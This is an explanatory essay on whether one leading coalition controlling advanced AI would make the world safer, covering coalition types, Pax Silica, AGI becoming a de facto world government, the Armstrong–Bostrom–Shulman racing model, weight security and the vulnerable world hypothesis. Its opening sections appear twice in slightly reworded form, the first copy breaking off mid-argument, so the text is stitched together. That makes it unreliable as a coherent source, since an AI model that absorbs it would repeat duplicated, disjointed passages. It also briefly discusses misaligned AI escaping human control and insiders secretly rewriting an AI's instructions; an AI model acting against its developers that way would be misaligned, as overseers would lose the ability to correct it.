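# Would control of advanced AI by a single coalition make the world safer?

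## What would it mean for one coalition to control a transformative technology?

A transformative technology changes wealth and military power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Advanced AI is the main candidate today, and nuclear weapons are the precedent people cite most often. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, each argued that the United States and its democratic allies should build the most powerful AI first and use their lead to set terms for everyone else. Other writers want allied governments to build the technology together in a single project with no competitors. Critics of both plans fear that seeking such control could lead to war, and that gaining it could lead to a tyranny nobody can remove.

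### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would count a system that could replace any human remote worker. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a stricter definition in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), where the system must do nearly every economically useful task more cheaply than a human at any level of expertise. The world could have AGI in the first sense for some time before it had AGI in the second.

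Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress when AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round faster. Barnett and Scher note that this loop could run through software, chip design, chip manufacture or the whole economy. The software loop matters most for control because a project could run it on chips it already owns, without help from suppliers.

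A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the rest of the world. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. They also point out that this standard is demanding because other countries have nuclear weapons, so the holder would have to keep the expected damage from a retaliatory strike below a disastrous level. The United States had a large lead in the 1990s and outspent every rival, but it did not have a decisive advantage in this sense because it could not have attacked Russia without risking its own cities.

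The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with one highest decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere followed and enforced on one another. A coalition with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton but might choose not to. States could also create one by treaty, without any of them first having such an advantage.

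### Four dangers

Barnett and Scher name the four catastrophes that most of the argument is about. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. The second is misuse through proliferation, in which dangerous capabilities spread by theft, copying or independent development until someone uses them, for example to make a biological weapon. The third is war between great powers. The fourth is power concentration with lock-in, in which a few people or institutions gain power that others can no longer check, and the resulting regime or set of values becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time.

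Reducing one of these risks can increase another. Barnett and Scher rate private AI development under light regulation as a high risk for misuse and a medium risk for war and bad lock-in. For a project in which the US government races for unilateral control over global AI development, they rate misuse as low, since fewer people hold the technology, but war and lock-in as high. They rate loss of control as high in both cases. Both researchers favour an international halt, and their ratings are judgements rather than calculations. Advocates of a leading coalition would dispute the rating for loss of control in particular, because they expect a secure lead to give the coalition more time to be cautious.

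### Three degrees of shared control

People use "international control of AI" for at least three arrangements that differ a great deal in what the members actually share.

The loosest arrangement is a club whose members share chips, or the minerals and machines needed to make them, and deny them to outsiders. Each member still trains whatever AI it can. The nearest existing case is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Seven states signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026 (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026). The European Union joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The framework is not binding, but it pushes members towards joint projects and coordinated export controls (Stanciuc, *Pax Silica*, 2026). In November 2026 ten governments went further with the San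 Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop unauthorised transfer and misuse of sensitive AI technology. Its signatories include India, Israel, Japan, Qatar and the United Kingdom (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). A club of this kind can affect who gets chips, but it does not give Japan, for example, a vote on how an American company's model behaves.

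Under common rules, separate developers keep their own projects but obey the same limits and accept the same checks. The usual models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states renounce nuclear weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) distinguishes AI versions of these institutions from a US-led allied partnership for AI. The distinction is useful because a body can inspect AI projects without owning one. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), largely follows the common-rules approach. Its parties would form a coalition with a technical body that maintains and clarifies limits on AI research, development and deployment. The coalition would verify that members comply, but would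 not build superintelligence for them.

In the closest form of coalition control, several governments jointly own, sponsor and oversee a single organisation that trains frontier AI, and they ban all other such training in their territory. Scholars have looked for precedents in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and in CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* adds Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network.

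The three arrangements give members different options when they object to something. A member of a chip club can withhold its machines, while a party to common rules can demand an inspection or leave. Only an owner of the joint project can vote on what the AI itself will do, and that vote matters only if the voting rules give it some weight.

### Who belongs, and who decides

A coalition is exclusive if it shuts out rivals and inclusive if the main rivals belong to it. The number of members is a poor guide to which kind it is. Pax Silica has about two dozen members but is exclusive because it leaves out China. The draft treaty on superintelligence would be inclusive from the start, even though its executive council would begin with only two members, the United States and China.

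Washington has been trying to make its coalition more exclusive. Stanciuc, drawing on a Reuters report, describes an undated State Department draft letter to the 35 countries that signed a looser American statement on AI. The letter would tell them that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival AI framework. Kazakhstan had joined both. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether its text would change first. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the November signatories an "exclusive small circle".

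A group of states can also be a coalition in name while one member runs it. A reasonable test is whether the other members can stop the strongest one from doing what it wants. Pax Silica looks weak on this test because the United States launched it and is now drafting the conditions of membership, although several other members make things the United States cannot do without. Forethought's plan for a joint project, modelled on Intelsat, would partly pass. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and settle most questions alone, but a few major decisions would require a larger majority. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as deliberate, on the grounds that limiting allies' influence makes the plan more feasible and avoids bureaucratic trouble.

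### Who controls frontier AI at the end of 2026

No joint project exists. A few American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the strongest systems, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026), but that would have been a national effort. Forethought calls its multinational plan a work in progress and does not intend to pursue it further for now.

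American AI companies depend on allied states. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, and Forethought counts the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as the other essential countries in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. These countries therefore have leverage over American AI, even though they have no formal say in it.

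Rivals may not distinguish much between an American company and the American state. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of US state power after its AlphaGo program beat the best human players at Go. The US military has since awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which gives the analysts more reason for that view.

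### Why the first AGI project might become a world government

This dispute may go beyond the usual questions of trade and arms control, because AI may not be an ordinary technology. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that whoever first builds AGI could end up governing the world without having set out to.

If developers can make an AI reliably follow the aims they give it, somebody has to choose those aims. Companies now write them down in documents known as constitutions or model specifications. No document covers every case, so someone must also have the power to amend it. The obvious arrangement is to give that authority to the project's governing board, which would then have the final say over how the AGI and every later system the project builds with it behave. Unlike a human army or civil service,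 whose members can refuse an order, an AI workforce that follows its specification would refuse only what the specification required it to refuse.

An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, could turn a modest lead into dominance. Suppose, for illustration, that one number measures AI capability, that this number doubles at regular intervals, and that the front-runner stays six months ahead of its rival. If capability doubles once a year, the front-runner is about 1.4 times as capable. If research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same six months contain six doublings, and the front-runner is 64 times as capable, even though the rival has not slowed down. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this expectation as part of a "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI does the research, each side's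 progress depends on the AI it already has, so the gap widens at an accelerating pace.

Superintelligence would give the project an enormous advantage over everyone else. Forethought speculates that the project could, for example, automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. Unless others checked it quickly, it would hold a decisive strategic advantage. It might still give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to elected leaders. But the project would be making that choice for the whole world, so it would already be, in effect, the world's government.

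How far the process gets depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to complete it, because its government has far more physical force, can watch what the company does, and can take it over when the stakes become clear. A national government has no higher authority above it, but foreign states could still restrain it by threatening war or by cutting off chip-making components until it gave them access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. A coalition of governments would be harder to restrain. It would have more military power than any single member, it could contain the entire semiconductor supply chain, and it would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. For example, the Netherlands can threaten to stop selling lithography machines to an American project, but outsiders would lose that means of pressure if the Netherlands were a part-owner.

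A project that outsiders cannot stop has more freedom to go slowly and more freedom to do harm, so both sides of the debate can cite the same facts. Forethought concludes that if a world government may emerge by accident, several democracies should run the project under an explicitly temporary arrangement, because the others could resist a member that turned authoritarian. It does not ask for a global democracy, because it thinks the United States would refuse and the additional gain would be small. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people with a voice by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by about ten. This comparison counts only people with a voice, so it leaves out how the coalition would treat the billions outside it and what their governments might do to prevent its rule. To address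 this, Forethought suggests offering non-members large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. It holds these recommendations weakly, and says that they follow from taking the world-government scenario seriously and leave out many other considerations.

### What the argument assumes

All of this depends on developers being able to make a superintelligence follow instructions. If they cannot, the board governs nothing and its membership hardly matters. Amadori and colleagues write that the dominance doctrine and the "extinction doctrine" differ on this point. Adherents of both expect much the same pace of progress, but those of the extinction doctrine expect humans to lose control of the resulting AI. Barnett and Scher, who share that view, think a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction whichever country built it.

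Forethought's scenario also requires the intelligence explosion to be fast, long and concentrated. Rapid progress that soon hits a limit would let rivals catch up, and progress that needs a steady flow of new chips or outside data would let suppliers block it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half gave at least even odds to a tenfold acceleration of technology within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. Forethought calls an intelligence explosion "fairly likely", but says only that nobody can rule out the extreme version its scenario needs. That is enough to justify planning for a world government, though it is far from a forecast that one will emerge.

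Superior AI must then convert into superior force, against opponents with nuclear weapons. I think this is the weakest link.

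## What would it mean for one coalition to control a transformative technology?

A transformative technology changes wealth and military power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Advanced artificial intelligence is the main candidate today, and nuclear weapons are the most commonly cited precedent. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, each argued that the United States and its democratic allies should reach the most powerful AI first and use the lead to set terms for everyone else. Other writers want allied governments to build the technology together in a single project without competitors. Critics of both plans fear that trying to gain such control could start a war, and that success could lead to a tyranny nobody can remove.

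### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would count a system that could replace any human remote worker. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a stricter definition. The system must do nearly every economically useful task more cheaply than a human at any level of expertise. Capable AI remote workers could be on the market for some time before any system met this stricter definition.

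Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress that occurs when AI develops better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. Barnett and Scher note that this loop could run through software, chip design, chip manufacture or the whole economy. The software version matters most for control, because a project could run it on chips it already owns, without a supplier's help.

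A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the rest of the world. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. They also point out that this standard is demanding because the holder would have to keep the expected damage from another country's nuclear retaliation below a disastrous level. The United States of the 1990s had a large lead and outspent every rival, but it lacked a decisive advantage in this sense because it could not have attacked Russia without risking its own cities.

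The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) used it for a world order with one highest decision-maker, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere followed and enforced on one another. A coalition with a decisive strategic advantage could choose whether to create a singleton. States could also create one by treaty, without any of them first gaining such an advantage.

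### Four dangers

Barnett and Scher name the four catastrophes that most of the argument is about. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. The second is misuse through proliferation, in which dangerous capabilities spread by theft, copying or independent development until someone uses them, for example to make a biological weapon. The third is war between great powers. The fourth is power concentration with lock-in, in which a few people or institutions gain power that others can no longer check, and the resulting regime or set of values becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time.

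A measure that reduces one of these risks can increase another. Barnett and Scher rate private AI development under light regulation as a high risk for misuse and a medium risk for war and bad lock-in. If the US government instead races for unilateral control over global AI development, they rate the risk of misuse as low, because fewer people hold the technology, but the risks of war and lock-in as high. They rate the risk of loss of control as high in both cases. Both researchers favour an international halt, and their ratings are based on judgement rather than calculation. Advocates of a leading coalition would dispute the rating for loss of control in particular, because they expect a secure lead to give the coalition time to be cautious.

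### Three degrees of shared control

People use "international control of AI" for at least three arrangements that differ a great deal in what the members actually share.

The loosest arrangement is a club whose members share chips, or the minerals and machines needed to make them, and deny them to outsiders. Each member still trains whatever AI it can. The nearest existing case is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Seven states signed its declaration in December 2025, and the number of signatories had reached 25 by August 2026 (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026). The European Union joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The framework is not binding, but it pushes members towards joint projects and coordinated export controls (Stanciuc, *Pax Silica*, 2026). In November 2026 ten governments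 added the San Francisco Declaration against unauthorised transfer and misuse of sensitive AI technology. The signatories include India, Israel, Japan, Qatar and the United Kingdom (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). A club of this kind can affect who gets chips, but it gives a member such as Japan no vote on how an American company's model behaves.

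Under common rules, separate developers keep their own projects but obey the same limits and accept the same checks. The usual models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states renounce nuclear weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) distinguishes AI versions of both from a US-led allied partnership for AI. This distinction is useful because a body can inspect AI projects without owning one. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would adopt much of this approach. Its parties would form a coalition with a technical body that maintains and clarifies limits on AI research, development and deployment. The coalition would verify that members comply but would not build superintelligence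 on their behalf.

In the closest form of coalition control, several governments sponsor, jointly own and oversee a single organisation that trains frontier AI, and they agree to ban such training outside it. Scholars have looked for precedents in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and in CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* adds Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network.

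A member's options when it objects to something depend on the kind of coalition. A member of a chip club can withhold its machines, and a party to common rules can demand an inspection or leave. Only an owner of the joint project can vote on what the AI itself will do, and that vote matters only if the voting rules give it some weight.

### Who belongs, and who decides

A coalition is exclusive if it shuts out rivals and inclusive if the main rivals belong to it. The number of members is a poor guide to which kind it is. Pax Silica has about two dozen members but excludes China. The draft treaty on superintelligence would be inclusive from the start because its executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China.

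Washington has been trying to make its own coalition more exclusive. Stanciuc, drawing on a Reuters report, describes an undated State Department draft letter to the 35 countries that signed a looser American statement on AI. The letter would tell them they cannot belong to Pax Silica and China's rival AI framework at the same time. Kazakhstan had joined both. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether the text would change before then. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, criticizes the November declaration as the work of an "exclusive small circle".

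A group of states can also be a coalition in name while one member runs it. A reasonable test is whether the others can stop the strongest member from doing what it wants. Pax Silica looks weak on this test because Washington launched it and is now drafting the conditions of membership, although several other members make things the United States cannot do without. Forethought's plan for a joint project, modelled on Intelsat, is somewhere between a shared coalition and one run by a single member. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and settle most questions alone, but a few major decisions would need a larger share of the vote. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) presents the allies' limited influence as deliberate, on the grounds that it makes the plan more feasible and less likely to become bureaucratic.

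### Who controls frontier AI at the end of 2026

No joint project to build advanced AI exists. A few American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the strongest systems, and Chinese developers are some months behind. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but that would have been a national effort (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Forethought labels its multinational plan as work in progress and does not currently intend to pursue it further.

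American AI companies depend on allied states. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips. Forethought counts the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany among the other essential links in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. These countries therefore have leverage over American AI, though they have no formal say in it.

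Rivals may not distinguish much between an American company and the American state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of US state power. The Pentagon has since given them more reason to do so by awarding contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

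### Why the first AGI project might become a world government

This would be a fairly ordinary dispute about trade and arms control if AI were an ordinary technology, but AI might not be one. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar argue that whoever first builds AGI could end up governing the world without intending to.

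If developers can make an AI reliably follow the aims they give it, somebody has to choose those aims, which companies now write down in constitutions or model specifications. Someone must also decide the cases the document doesn't cover and have the power to amend it. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then have the last word on how the AGI and every later system the project builds behave. Unlike human soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order, an AI workforce that followed its specification would refuse only what its specification required it to refuse.

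An intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into dominance. Suppose, for illustration, that a single number measures AI capability, that it doubles at regular intervals, and that the front-runner stays six months ahead of its rival. If capability doubles once a year, the front-runner is about 1.4 times as capable. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead contains six doublings, which makes the front-runner 64 times as capable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this expectation as part of a "dominance doctrine". In this view, once AI does the research, each side's progress depends on the AI it already has, so the gap in capability widens at an accelerating pace.

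Superintelligence would give the project an enormous advantage over everyone else. Forethought speculates that the project could automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or use sabotage, persuasion or force to prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. Unless others checked it quickly, it would hold a decisive strategic advantage. It might still give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders. But that would be the project's own choice, and being able to make it for the whole world would already make the project, in effect, the world's government.

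How far the process gets depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to complete it, because its government starts with far more physical force, can watch what the company does, and can take it over when the stakes become clear. A national government has no higher authority over it, but foreign states could still restrain it by threatening war, or by cutting off chip-making components until it gave them access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. A coalition of governments would be harder to restrain. It would have more military power than any single member, it could contain the entire semiconductor supply chain, and it would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. For example, the Netherlands can threaten to stop selling lithography machines to an American project, but outsiders would lose that threat if the Netherlands were a part-owner.

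Both sides of the debate can use these facts, because a project that outsiders cannot stop is freer both to go slowly and to do harm. Forethought concludes that if a world government may emerge by accident, several democracies should run the project under an explicitly temporary arrangement, because the other members could resist any member that turned authoritarian. It does not ask for a global democracy, because it thinks the United States would refuse and argues that the additional gain would be small. Going from hundreds of millions of represented people to eight billion multiplies the number with a voice by roughly ten, compared with a hundred million when going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people.

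This arithmetic counts only how many would have a say at the top. It does not measure how the coalition would treat the billions of people outside it, or what their governments might do to prevent its rule. To address this, Forethought recommends offering non-members large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. It holds all these recommendations weakly, since they follow from taking the world-government scenario seriously and leave out many other considerations.

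### What the argument assumes

The coalition's board can govern a superintelligence only if developers can make it follow instructions. Amadori and colleagues identify control as the point where the dominance doctrine differs from the "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect much the same pace of progress but expect humans to lose control of the result. Barnett and Scher, who are among them, think a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction whichever country built it. Even if the AI is obedient, the board has to keep its authority. If one member seized the data centres, or a few insiders secretly rewrote the AI's instructions, the coalition would control the AI in name only.

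Forethought acknowledges that the intelligence explosion also has to be fast, long and concentrated. If rapid progress soon hit a limit, rivals could catch up, and if it needed a steady flow of new chips, suppliers could block it. Experts disagree about how likely such an explosion is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would accelerate more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Forethought calls an intelligence explosion "fairly likely", but says only that nobody can rule out the extreme version its scenario needs. That may be enough to justify planning for a world government, though it is far from a forecast that one will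 emerge.

The leader must then turn superior AI into superior force against nuclear-armed opponents, and this step looks the least certain. Some analysts imagine AI that locates every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence designed them. Other analysts expect spies to steal the technology before the leader can exploit it. Patell and Guest also think it is far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible.

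But foreign governments would have to act before anyone knew the answer. Patell and Guest warn that if a state merely believed the United States was about to gain such an advantage, it might attack to prevent this, even at some risk of nuclear war. Forethought expects that the prospect of a world government would make excluded countries more willing to steal model weights, cut corners on safety, or bomb the project's facilities.

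## Why might one leading coalition lower the risk of catastrophe?

Supporters of a leading coalition mostly accept that trying to get ahead may alarm rivals. But they think it would be worse to have many closely matched developers, none of which could slow down without falling behind. They argue that with fewer competitors, each has less reason to skimp on safety, and that a front-runner with a secure lead has time to stop and fix problems. They add that a few sites are easier to guard against theft than many, and that a single authority can forbid uses of AI that would be disastrous if even one person or state went ahead with them.

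The steps don't all need the same coalition. A chip club could create a lead without reducing the number of developers, and a joint project could reduce the number of sites without authority over outsiders.

### Fewer racers cut fewer corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of corner-cutting on safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60% chance of disaster.

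Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage over the second team D. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the runner-up to overtake. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. Standing aside is worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The runner-up is indifferent when

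s − D = s(1 − e), which gives s = D/e.

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader can afford min(1, D/e), and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If it tried for 0.6, the runner-up could overtake it by setting its own safety just under 0.4. Racing would be worth about 0.4 to the runner-up and standing aside only 0.3, so the runner-up would race and the leader would have to lower its safety level.

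Suppose a coalition forms and raises the lead to 0.3, but its rival comes to see the coalition's victory as no better than a disaster, so enmity rises to 1. The leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Had enmity stayed at 0.5, the same lead would have cut the risk to 40%. At this lead, the risk falls only if enmity stays below 0.75. In general, a bigger lead makes the world safer only if it grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. The enmity in this calculation is the runner-up's, so a coalition that reassures its rival can take more precautions even if its lead stays the same.

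The size of the lead is partly luck, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters much more than dropping precautions, and the risk falls. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1, where the largest possible difference in capability helps a team as much as dropping every precaution.

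| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from five teams to two always lowers the risk of catastrophe if enmity stays the same, so they recommend encouraging groups to merge. But if merging also doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1, and all capabilities are public, the risk stays at about 67%.

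Adding teams can lower the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. If skill matters a great deal (μ = 6, enmity 0.5), the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

A less intuitive finding is that the risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak, or a leader that sees a rival close behind, has a reason to take more risks. A coalition that publishes capability rankings or inspects its rivals could therefore increase the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

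I would trust this model for the direction of its effects but not for its percentages, because it assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, that each team makes one choice, and that merging teams does not pool their talent. An alliance of governments would not reduce the number of racing teams if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept competing as before.

### A secure lead buys time

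A developer discovers problems while building a system and has to be able to stop when it finds one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain this with a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, there is a limit at any time to how capable a system a developer could handle safely, and development is safe as long as the most capable system it has built stays below that limit. Tests for deception or dangerous skills can warn a developer that it is about to exceed the limit, but the warning is useless if the developer can't stop.

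Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this as an argument against racing, but it also explains why someone would want a large lead. A company two weeks ahead of its nearest rival would lose first place if it took three months to investigate a suspicious test result, while a company with a two-year lead would still finish well ahead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei proposes getting such a lead by denying autocracies chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, so that democracies could use the extra time to build powerful AI more carefully.

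A coalition has more time for safety research if it gains a six-month lead by slowing its rival than if it gains the same lead by speeding up its own development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it for safety work before a more capable one replaces it.

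Advocates of fast development reply that safety researchers need frontier systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI also slows the research that would make it safe. If they are right, pausing while models are weak achieves little, and the coalition should save most of its lead for the period just before dangerous systems arrive. It would then have to recognise that period when it comes. Saving the lead also does nothing for the slower work of passing laws and negotiating agreements, which more capable AI can speed up only so much.

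The coalition would also have to use the time its lead provides. A lead would let it pause without falling behind, but would also make it tempting to press on for profits or military advantage. Amodei complains that US policymakers have largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation because there is so much money in AI. Those pressures seem unlikely to disappear once the coalition is ahead. A plan that relies on using a lead to pause therefore needs rules, agreed beforehand, about what would trigger a pause and who could order one.

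### Fewer sites are easier to guard

Every independent project holds its own copy of a dangerous technology. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing the model weights from any given site, and that thefts at different sites are independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 41% with five sites and 10% with one. A single site would attract more determined attackers, but consolidation would still reduce the risk of theft as long as that site's annual risk stayed below 41%.

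AI companies' security has much room for improvement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, where the top level means withstanding the highest-priority operations of a well-resourced state. In 2025 they put AI companies at around level two or three, and doubted that quick fixes over a few months would raise them to level four or five. A coalition could spend more on guards, vetting and secure hardware than a company would choose to, and it would have only one or two sites to protect. But a multinational project would have staff from several countries, and every member government that received a copy of the model weights would be another place to steal them from.

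Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the Soviet Union would have built its bomb within another year or two even without them, so perfect security would have given the United States only that much extra time. A coalition leading in AI would also face a kind of copying that requires no break-in, because a competitor can train its own model on the outputs of a better one. To prevent that, the coalition would have to control who may use its models as well as who can access the weights.

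### One authority can ban disastrous uses

Theft is dangerous because some technologies may be too destructive for many people to have. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

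Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million were willing to destroy a city and impossible to deter, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what is forbidden, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's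 population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

How much a coalition would help depends on where the danger comes from. If individuals can cause mass destruction, every country has to police them, and Bostrom thinks even one country failing to do so would be unacceptable. A coalition has no authority in the countries it excludes, so it would have to persuade or coerce them, or keep the technology from reaching them. If the damage comes from many small contributions, as in a much worse version of global warming, the coalition would also need to restrict nearly everyone.

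The case closest to the AI race is one where governments see the danger but feel unable to wait. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would settle the matter. They would have wanted humanity to wait, but they might still have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. An authority with no competitor could have finished the study before deciding whether to test.

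A single authority gives no such protection against an honest mistake. Bostrom also considers technologies with a hidden flaw, which even perfectly coordinated governments would go ahead with because they believed the benefits outweighed the risks. A coalition would be in this position if, after thorough testing, it was wrongly convinced that its superintelligence was safe.

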